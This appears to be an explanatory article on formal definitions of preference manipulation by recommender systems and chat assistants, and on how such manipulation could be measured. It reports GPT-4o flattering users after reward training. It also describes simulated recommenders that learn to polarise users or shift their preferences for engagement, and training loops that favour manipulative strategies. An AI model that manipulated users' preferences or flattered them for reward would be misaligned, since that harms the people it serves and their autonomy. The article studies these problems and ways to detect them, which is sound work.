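# Formal definitions of preference manipulation and how they could be tested

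## What is a preference, and when is changing one manipulation?

In artificial intelligence research, preference manipulation means changing what a person wants by illegitimate means. Most of the concern is about recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or products a person sees on a platform, and chat assistants, which answer people using a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Companies train both on people's reactions, and both can affect those people. Researchers disagree about which of these effects count as manipulation, and each view requires a different measurement.

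### How the systems learn from people

The For You feed on the social network X is a convenient example because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through that code. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes the rest with advertisements. The release lacks the trained models and many live settings, so outsiders can often see what a component does but not how strong its effect is.

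The ranking step matters most here. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives its formula. A post's score is S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction (a like, a repost, a reply) and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. In the 2023 version, the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. X published new weights in August 2026 that cut the reply weight to 5.0.

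Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 30% chance of liking post B with no chance of replying. Under the 2023 weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 and ranks above B, which scores 0.15. If the reply weight were 5.0 and the like weight stayed at 0.5, A would score 0.10 and rank below B, even though the user's predicted reactions would be the same. Li and Gao point out that predicting reactions is a forecasting task, but how much each reaction is worth is the platform's judgement.

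Clicks and views are used as stand-ins for what people want. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that they are skewed, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. She also describes a loop in which people's behaviour provides training data for the algorithm that selects what they see, which then affects their behaviour. Her paper offers a framework but no new experiment, so it explains how a feed could shift preferences without establishing that one has.

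A chat assistant learns from ratings of its replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The company takes a model already trained on general text, tunes it on examples of ideal answers, then gives it prompts and scores its replies with a set of reward signals. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The signals include correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer.

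In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, adding a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal and that user feedback probably amplified the problem. The small group of users who tried the version before launch had seemed to like it, so approval alone is a poor guide to whether an assistant treats people well. OpenAI described the model's behaviour but reported no measurement of whether users' preferences changed.

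### Three uses of the word "preference"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. Because nobody can observe an evaluation directly, researchers use three indirect methods and call the result of each a "preference".

One definition equates a preference with a pattern of choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938 to rid economics of mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not go that far, and the common view today is that a preference is something mental, which choices only indicate. Recommender systems still work much as Samuelson suggested, counting someone who plays jazz every evening as preferring jazz.

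Another way to learn people's preferences is to ask them. A survey answer or a star rating is a stated preference, and it can cover options that the person never gets to choose between. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people may answer dishonestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. They add that platforms have widely abandoned ratings because ratings are worse at predicting behaviour. That is a weak reason to abandon them if the aim is to learn what users value rather than to predict their behaviour.

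The remaining use of the word "preference" is for a hidden quantity, called utility or reward, that the researcher infers from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]). E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. Training from human feedback also assumes that a utility or reward function can represent what people prefer.

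Choices alone do not determine what a person prefers. Suppose a listener picks song A over song B 73% of the time. The model fits if A is worth one unit more than B and β is 1, but it fits equally well if A is worth half a unit more and β is 2. If β can be negative, the model also fits when B is worth one unit more and β is −1, which would describe someone who tends to choose what they like less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out this last reading. Researchers therefore need an assumption about how people err that does not come from the choices themselves.

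A fall in β can be mistaken for a change in preference. If the listener is merely tired and β falls from 1 to 0.5, the share of choices for A falls to 62%. A researcher who held β at 1 would report a weaker preference for A.

A change in preference also needs to be distinguished from a change in options, beliefs, mood or habit. Suppose a man watches recipe videos for six months and ends up cooking without meat. If the feed stopped offering him meat recipes, his choices may have changed while his beliefs and preferences stayed the same. If he came to believe that meat is bad for his heart, his belief changed but his wish to stay healthy did not. His preference has changed only if he would now pick the vegetable dish from the same menu with the same beliefs as before. A passing mood can look like a change in preference until the old taste returns. A habit can too, since he may cook lentils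 every Tuesday without comparing them with anything else.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences, which are about what the world ought to be like, from beliefs, which are about what it is like. Their definition of preference covers any conscious or automatic process that produces liking or disliking, including emotional reactions and habits. This breadth suits a call for research across many disciplines. It is less suited to a test, because a temporary bad mood would then register as a changed preference.

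### What a causal claim compares

A feed's influence on someone's preferences is the difference between their preferences after using it and what those preferences would have been without it. Comparing the person before and after does not isolate this influence, because preferences also change with age, a new job or a new friend. Researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, so they must estimate the other. They do this most reliably by randomly assigning people to groups with or without the feed and comparing the groups' averages.

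Random assignment is a form of intervention, which means setting a variable's value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and then observing what follows. People who see many running videos may run more than others, but this could be because the software shows those videos to people who already run. Using a coin toss to decide who sees the videos rules out that explanation. The effect may still be indirect. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preference cause each other, so a feed might first get someone to run, and running might then lead them to like it.

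"Without the feed" is ambiguous. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask whether it means random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform. Each would be a baseline policy (a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action). The same feed can have a large influence relative to one baseline and almost none relative to another.

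### From influence to manipulation

Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises and is rewarded in training when the pupil learns more. The program has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. People can also request influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them to study more maths. The school example also extends to preferences. If the program leaves the pupil enjoying maths by the end of the year, it has changed a preference, but few parents would call that manipulation.

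A definition of manipulation therefore needs more than influence, and usually adds a condition on how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through facts and sound reasons that leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception, which the paper treats as a special case of manipulation, deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's options. Nudging changes how a choice is arranged, as when a government registers people as organ donors unless they opt out.

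These distinctions are not clear-cut. Someone can manipulate a friend into not flying by listing real, recent plane crashes, so manipulation does not require falsehood. Carroll and colleagues doubt that graphic pictures of the damage from smoking are clearly manipulative, even though the pictures add no new information. They instead organise possible definitions around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A definition can require any combination of these.

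A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would raise its reward in training. A recommender rewarded for watch time has this incentive if it can draw people into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. The system may never act on the incentive, perhaps because it had too little data to learn how. A longer planning horizon gives it more opportunity, since it takes more than one recommendation to make someone addicted.

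Intent is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They take no position on machine minds. They consider intent because a system trying out actions at random might do something covert and harmful that also happens to further its objective. A definition based only on the other three features would call this manipulation, though it looks more like an accident. The practical drawback is that, in 2023, they found no consensus on how to measure intent.

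Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and as coercion if they don't. But a gambler may know exactly how an app works on him, resent it and still give in, with every other option open to him, and that doesn't seem like coercion. Covertness is also hard to measure. Few users understand how their feed works, so nearly every recommender would count as covert, and asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

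On one account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system harms a person if the person would have been better off on balance had it not acted. Data alone cannot settle whether a person was harmed in this sense, because the answer can depend on contested values, as when a system moves a voter to the left or the right. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm from outcome harm. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, but does outcome harm only if it works and leaves the person worse off. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tries to frighten someone into buying a cheap and useless warranty, and fails, has done process harm but would probably escape the ban.

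Franklin and colleagues start from the change in the person, and distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and preference manipulation. Whether a change is permissible or manipulative depends partly on how the person views it. People have preferences about what to prefer, called meta-preferences, and about how their preferences form. A smoker may wish he did not want cigarettes and still object to a subliminal message that removes the craving. Under the account of autonomy the paper draws on, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction is not. Unconscious techniques are also unacceptable, because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want. Franklin and colleagues give no formula for the boundary and call for legal and ethical frameworks to draw it.

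In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence. They also report that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. As with the maths program, efforts to minimise manipulation could make AI systems less useful for teaching.

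## What would the user have wanted without the system?

One family of definitions uses a formula to compare what the user wants with the system to what they would have wanted without it. To write the formula, researchers need a model in which preferences can change, and they must decide what "without the system" means.

### A decision model in which people change

Engineers often describe a machine that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the machine can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores what happens. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. The reward function is fixed, so if it represents what a user wants, the model cannot represent a user whose preferences change.

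*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) removes that limit with the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. As in an ordinary MDP, S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, and each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ. T gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the machine's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another.

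In the paper's main example, an AI system interacts with a man called Bob. At each step, it can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at +100. Whenever the system does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind or stays in it.

To define influence, the paper assumes a policy of inaction, π_noop, which always does nothing. Any policy leads the person through a sequence of states of mind θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Chance plays a part, so the model gives each possible sequence a probability. The natural reward evolution is the distribution of these sequences under inaction, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop). A policy π influences the person if

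P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop).

If the system takes no action for three steps, Bob's sequence is "original, original, original". If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, his sequence is "original, converted, converted". The sequences differ, so the system influences him.

Under this definition, a difference of any size counts as influence. A policy that raises Bob's chance of conversion from 1% to 1.1% influences him, and so does one that converts him for certain. Side effects also count. A system trained only to act as randomly as possible has no incentive to change anyone, but its random actions may still leave people with different preferences than if it had done nothing.

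The definition also doesn't separate good influence from bad. The paper retells Bob's story with an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user into feeling energetic. The mathematical structure is the same, but the influence no longer looks clearly objectionable. Influence in this sense is much broader than manipulation, and the program that teaches a pupil to enjoy maths also exerts it.

The definition also covers more than preference change. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods of learning a reward function from people's feedback mix them together. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver that a bridge has closed, and she no longer wants the route across it. θ changes because her rating of the route has changed, even though she still wants to get home quickly. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief or a full stomach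 should generally not count as a changed reward function, but they let the boundary depend on which changes the learning method can distinguish. A test built on this definition would therefore detect changed evaluations, and researchers would need further evidence to call them changed preferences.

### Scoring the departure in a recommender

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a numerical version in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, as a way to check a recommender for unwanted preference shifts before releasing it. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item of content as a list of the same length, x. The person's engagement with an item is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

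If the only topics are gardening and politics, a woman's preferences might be (0.8, 0.6). A video purely about gardening is (1, 0), so her engagement with it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. Her engagement with a purely political video, (0, 1), is 0.6.

The paper's metric, D, scores every item she picks from the feed twice. One score uses the preferences she has by then, u_t^π, where π is the recommender's policy. The other uses a set of reference preferences that the researchers trust, u_t^safe. D adds up the differences, averaged over chance:

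D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe].

The reasoning is that if she enjoys her picks far more than she would have with the reference preferences, the feed has probably moved her tastes towards its own content.

Suppose her preferences are (0.6, 0.8) after some months on the feed, and the reference is her starting preferences. If she now picks the political video, D = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If she picks the gardening video, D = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If she picks one of each, D = 0. Her preferences have moved equally far in all three cases.

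The paper calls D a distance, but a true distance is never negative and is zero only between identical things. The ordinary straight-line distance between her old and new preferences is about 0.28 whichever video she picks. The difference matters if engineers use D as a penalty in training, because a recommender that has already turned her towards politics could lower D by showing her gardening videos, without restoring her old preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could replace D.

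The paper tries two references. The first is the person's initial preferences, which the paper describes as very crude because this reference flags every change. The second is natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a person who could see and attend to all the available content, without a recommender choosing a small part of it. No such person exists, so the paper instead uses the preferences someone would develop with a random feed. If a random feed would also have brought the woman to (0.6, 0.8), D against this reference would be zero.

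Here, "safe" means only that the researchers do not expect the changes described by the references to be especially harmful. A large departure from the references is a reason to investigate. The researchers accept that this will sometimes flag harmless recommenders.

### Predicting preferences under a feed nobody has seen

To compute D before release, a company needs to know what users' preferences would be under a policy that hasn't been used yet. Nobody can observe these preferences, so the 2022 method estimates them from records of what past users saw and what they picked.

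The method assumes a choice rule, a version of the Boltzmann model that uses the dot product x · u as the value of item x. The engineers then train a neural network on the records. Given a user's history so far, the network outputs possible current preferences and a probability for each. The choice rule converts these into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next feed, and training adjusts the network until users' actual picks get a high probability. Because the network never receives anyone's true preferences, it learns whatever preferences would best explain the picks.

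The engineers can then simulate a new policy. The network estimates the user's current preferences, the new policy produces a feed, and the choice rule produces a simulated pick. The software adds the feed and the pick to the user's history as if they were real, then repeats the cycle. The average over many simulated futures shows how preferences would probably develop.

This predicts what will happen from now on, but the old recommender may already have changed the users. To estimate what they would have wanted had they used a different recommender from the start, the paper trains another network to infer their initial preferences from their later picks, then simulates forward from those preferences under the different recommender. These estimates were generally somewhat less accurate in the paper's tests.

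The method depends heavily on the choice rule. Different preferences can produce the same picks, as in the example of the listener and the two songs, so the records alone are not enough to determine which preferences are right. The network also has to predict reactions to feeds unlike those in its records, so it needs records from many different policies.

### The 2022 simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this only on simulated users, because they needed to know the true preferences to check the estimates. They used 7,500 of their 10,000 recorded trajectories for training and the rest for checking. Each trajectory was a series of 10 interactions. The simulation represented types of content as points on a circle and a user's preference as a direction on that circle. Users' preferences started near 130°.

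The researchers compared myopic recommenders, which maximise engagement at the next step only, with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise it over many steps. They trained each kind with and without a penalty for departing from the two references. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 trajectories when they used the simulated users' true behaviour for both training and scoring.

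| Recommender | Engagement | Same picks scored by initial preferences | Same picks scored by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement and moved users furthest, gathering them in one region of the circle. Under their initial preferences, users would have got essentially no value from what they now chose (−0.08). The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, reinforcement learning left users closer to both references. Its engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which the paper describes as slight. Its D against initial preferences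 was 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so the paper's results also include negative values.

The rise in the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. Write r for engagement, r₀ for the score under initial preferences and r₁ for the score under random-feed preferences. The two values of D are then r − r₀ and r − r₁. If the penalty gives each a weight of one third, the training target is

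r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − r₁) = ⅓(r + r₀ + r₁),

which is a third of the sum in the table. The paper did give the three scores equal weight in training, so the penalised recommenders were practising for the test that they then passed. Their high sums show that the training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the sum is a good measure of their interests, which the paper assumes.

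The researchers also built in the conditions for manipulation. Simulated users near 270° chose more predictably (β = 4) than users near 80° (β = 1), so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards 270°. Users also adopted preferences that they expected to be easy to satisfy, and expected future feeds to resemble the current one. This rule, adapted from a theory in economics, guarantees that feeds change preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive. The experiment therefore tests whether their method can detect and reduce a shift that they knew would occur, but provides no evidence about how often real feeds cause one.

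A company would have to use the learned network instead of true preferences. An auditor relying on the network's estimates would have ranked penalised reinforcement learning above the unpenalised kind, as the true scores did, but would have underestimated how far the unpenalised recommenders moved people. For the unpenalised recommender in the table, the true D against the random-feed reference was 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, and the network's estimate was 3.53. For another, trained on reactions simulated by the network, the true value was 8.23 and the estimate was 5.01.

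The records also suited the task unusually well, because half of them came from a policy that served the random feed's even mix of content 80% of the time. The network therefore had plenty of data close to the baseline it had to predict. A commercial platform that rarely shows random content would have much less data like this.

### A limit on influence

The DR-MDP definition treats all departures from the baseline alike, whatever their size. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a constraint called bounded influence, which tolerates some departure but limits it. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

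Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance and θ_t now stands for preferences only, because their model tracks beliefs separately. The gaps must add up to no more than a total budget, Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and no single gap may exceed a cap, Δ(t) ≤ δ_max.

Suppose the budget is 3 and the cap is 0.5. A system that causes gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over four weeks has used 1.0 of its budget and is within both limits. A gap of 0.6 in the first week would exceed the cap.

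Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at each moment, so a system could open a gap of 0.5 overnight and still comply. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. A gap of only 0.1 uses up the whole budget of 3 in thirty weeks, so even a small permanent change will exceed any fixed budget if the researchers follow the person for long enough.

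Comparing expected preferences can also hide a large effect. Suppose a moderate voter would stay moderate under the baseline, and a system makes her equally likely to end up far left or far right. Her average position is the same in both cases, so Δ is zero. The DR-MDP definition compares whole distributions, so it would count this as influence.

Kanwal and Tran propose a framework but don't run an experiment, and they leave others to set the distance, the budget, the cap and the baseline. Where preferences are hidden, they suggest comparing how people would act in one fixed situation, which is practical but goes back to measuring choices.

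### Does the baseline decide the answer?

All of these definitions need a baseline, and the main objection to them is that choosing the baseline already decides what counts as undue influence. Researchers have had the same dispute about "algorithmic amplification", the extra reach a platform's software gives some content. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* describes it as reach beyond what content would have had under "some other neutral baseline". Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, argue that no available baseline is obviously natural or impartial.

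An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A woman rates her interest in politics at 4 out of 10 when she joins a social network and at 7 a year later. There was an election that year, and she follows several journalists who post all day. Suppose researchers somehow knew how interested she would have been otherwise.

| Baseline | Her interest after a year under the baseline | Influence of the feed |
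|---|---|---|
| Preferences frozen at the start | 4 | +3 |
| Random feed | 3 | +4 |
| Chronological feed | 7 | 0 |
| No platform | 5 | +2 |

Frozen preferences are the easiest baseline to use, since they don't require predicting how the user would have changed without the system. But this only compares preferences before and after use, so a change caused by an election would be attributed to the feed. As a training target, frozen preferences would also reward a system for keeping people as they are, which few people would want for a fifteen-year-old's taste in books and which the 2022 paper explicitly rejects as a goal.

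A random feed removes the recommender's selection but not everyone else's. If most uploads are celebrity gossip, most of a random feed will be too. A random feed also changes people. In the 2022 simulation, it drew users from around 130° towards 80°. Those users had to pick something from every feed, whereas a real person shown random uploads might close the app. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) considers penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but finds the random-feed reference unsatisfactory.

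An advantage of a chronological feed is that people have used one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) considers it a plausible baseline for Twitter, whose designers built the service around one, but sees no natural choice for YouTube, Netflix, Spotify or Amazon. Stray and colleagues add that chronological order favours accounts that post often and offers no defence against spam. In the invented case, the feed's measured influence is zero because the journalists post constantly. Even *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a field audit that compares X's two feeds, has to allow for activity on one feed affecting the other.

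A comparison with no platform measures the effect of the whole service, including the hours it takes from other activities. That is too broad for judging the ranking software, since the woman may have picked up her interest from a cousin's posts, which she would have seen in any order. The result also depends on what she would have done instead, such as watching television or using a rival app. For a chat assistant, the alternative could be a search engine, a friend or no answer. Akbulut and colleagues used a static flip card as their comparison without AI.

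Defining inaction in the DR-MDP raises the same difficulty, because a recommender has no obvious way of doing nothing. One example in the 2024 paper treats showing ordinary news instead of clickbait as inaction, on the grounds that a site ranking by users' votes would show news by default. The paper calls this choice somewhat arbitrary and recommends particular caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define.

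The objection is decisive against the view that influence is wrong because it departs from a baseline, but it is much weaker against the measurements. Once researchers name a baseline, the size of the departure is a question of fact, and the decision at hand often determines which baseline is relevant. A regulator considering whether to make platforms offer a chronological feed needs the comparison with that feed, which gives 0 in the invented case. A parent deciding whether to allow the app at all needs the comparison with no platform, which gives +2. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one of them as "the influence of the feed" would mislead either the regulator or the parent.

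No choice of baseline will separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path already involves harm, such as addiction. A program that helps a gambler stop moves him further from that path than one that ignores him. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* notes that some users are glad a recommender changed their tastes, and argues that only their meta-preferences can reveal this. A system can also be harmful when it departs little from the baseline. If a betting app addicts a gambler exactly as its competitor would have, its influence relative to that competitor is zero.

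## Does the system gain by changing what users want?

Under baseline definitions, an accidental side effect and a strategy that earns reward count as the same if they change the user equally. Incentive-based definitions distinguish them by whether changing the user would raise the system's reward in training. Researchers can sometimes work this out before anyone uses the system, if they know how its actions, the user and the reward affect one another.

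### The diagram and the test

A causal influence diagram is a graph of those effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) build it from three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects. An arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it chooses.

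Their diagram of a feed has five nodes. The user's original opinions affect the software's model of those opinions, which the software uses to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions. The posts and the later opinions affect clicks, which are the utility. Posts can raise clicks directly, because the user likes them, or indirectly, by changing the user's opinions.

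A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if it can raise its reward by changing X. The formal definition starts from an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected reward, U. It then supposes that X alone takes the value it would have had if the system had made some other decision, d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected reward:

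E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Suppose a political post raises a man's interest in politics and a cookery post does not. He clicks on the political post 60% of the time if his interest has risen and 30% of the time if it hasn't, and he clicks on the cookery post 40% of the time. The feed gets the most clicks by showing the political post, which he clicks on 60% of the time. If he saw that post but kept the interests he would have had after the cookery post, he would click on it 30% of the time. The feed gains from the change in his interests, so it has an incentive to cause that change. If he clicked on the political post 60% of the time whatever his interests, the change would be a side effect and the feed would have no incentive to cause it.

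Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive over X exactly when a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) runs from the decision through X to the utility. In the feed, posts → later opinions → clicks is such a path. No directed path runs from the posts through the original opinions, because those opinions came before the posts.

If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path is much less informative, because it shows only that some set of numbers would create an incentive, and the real numbers may not. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and the test's accuracy depends on the arrows that the researchers drew.

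Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by changing the reward. The company would train a separate model to predict clicks from the user's original preferences, and reward the feed for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Changing the user's preferences would then not increase the feed's reward. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. The company might achieve this by collecting data on posts that people saw one at a time.

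### User tampering

The incentive can exist even if the software keeps no record of anyone's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends were in the photographs. The software's records of them are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a node for hidden interests, which creates a path from each recommendation through the user's later interests to later clicks and reward.

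Kasirzadeh and Evans call the resulting problem user tampering. It is "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward by influencing users' interests. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its trained policy makes a different recommendation from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. This definition compares two trained systems, whereas the baseline definitions compare two versions of the user. Because training involves chance, two runs in the same world could also differ in one situation, so a practical test would have to compare many runs.

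They demonstrated exploitation in a simulation. A program recommended 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and learned from the user's clicks through Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. By design, articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance.

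With left-wing users, the trained program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, and served that user's existing tastes.

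A much simpler program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten articles and then staying with the most successful source. The Q-learning program therefore polarised people for little extra reward, which a diagram could not have shown. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into the simulation, so their result shows that a learner can find such an opportunity, but not that one exists in real feeds. They also use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, though the simulation represented the change as a change in the probability of clicking.

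They doubt that predicted clicks would solve the problem. If a user independently becomes interested in politics, a feed that relies on an old model of her tastes will keep showing her little about it. Updating the model would require separating changes the feed caused from those it didn't, which is the baseline problem again.

### Incentives that a training method hides

A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's incoming data that the program itself causes. A feed can cause it by changing what its users are interested in or which people use it. Only a change of interests could be a preference shift. If a feed drives moderate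 users away, its average user becomes more extreme even though nobody's interests have changed.

The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the learning method would not pick it up even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. Engineers can try to hide incentives by making a system myopic, so that training rewards only the immediate result of each action. Krueger and colleagues used a game to test whether this works. In the game, a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A truly myopic program should always defect, which is the desired result in this test.

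Simple myopic learners almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the programs often cooperated because the outer loop had selected copies that did well over time, even though training still rewarded each copy only for the current round.

In a simulated news feed, the same outer loop produced more accurate recommenders and larger, faster changes in users' interests. Among recommenders with accuracy below 60%, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training, so the incentive seems to have influenced only the more accurate ones.

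Companies also have outer loops, since they retrain their models and keep the versions that perform best. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that this selection could favour long-term manipulative strategies even if each model optimises a short-term measure. A diagram of a single training step would omit that incentive. Krueger and colleagues tried to hide it by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the game but not in the news feed.

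### How the planning horizon changes the incentive

In the DR-MDP paper, Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. They first score each step by Bob's state of mind at that step, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one +100. The total score therefore depends on the number of steps. Recommenders that maximise engagement over time effectively score steps the same way, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

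| Steps counted | Total if the system always influences Bob | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | 0 |
| 10 | +800 | 0 |

Under the paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. Over two steps, doing nothing is as good as influencing Bob, so there is no incentive, but over three or more steps there is one.

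The DR-MDP definition of an incentive is broader than the instrumental control incentive. Suppose the posts that earn the most clicks also give people a taste for bright colours, but this taste never affects their clicks. Every optimal policy influences users, so there is an incentive under the DR-MDP definition. But there is no instrumental control incentive over the taste, because no causal path leads from it to the clicks.

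Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible states of mind, in which the system can cause a permanent change from one to the other and nothing depends on chance. If the average reward per step possible after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss occurs once while the gain accumulates. For example, if the system lost 100 units of reward by changing someone and then gained 1 per step, its total gain would exceed the loss from step 102.

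The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because his preferences revert whenever the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is the same if the system keeps acting. The theorem is about the best possible policy, which a real system may never find.

Shortening the horizon, which seems the obvious remedy, can create an incentive of its own. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns more than real news at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with the feed. With invented numbers, suppose a real story earns 5, while clickbait earns 8 and reduces every later item to 2. A system that counts only one step chooses clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 12 and three real stories earn 15, so the longer horizon favours news.

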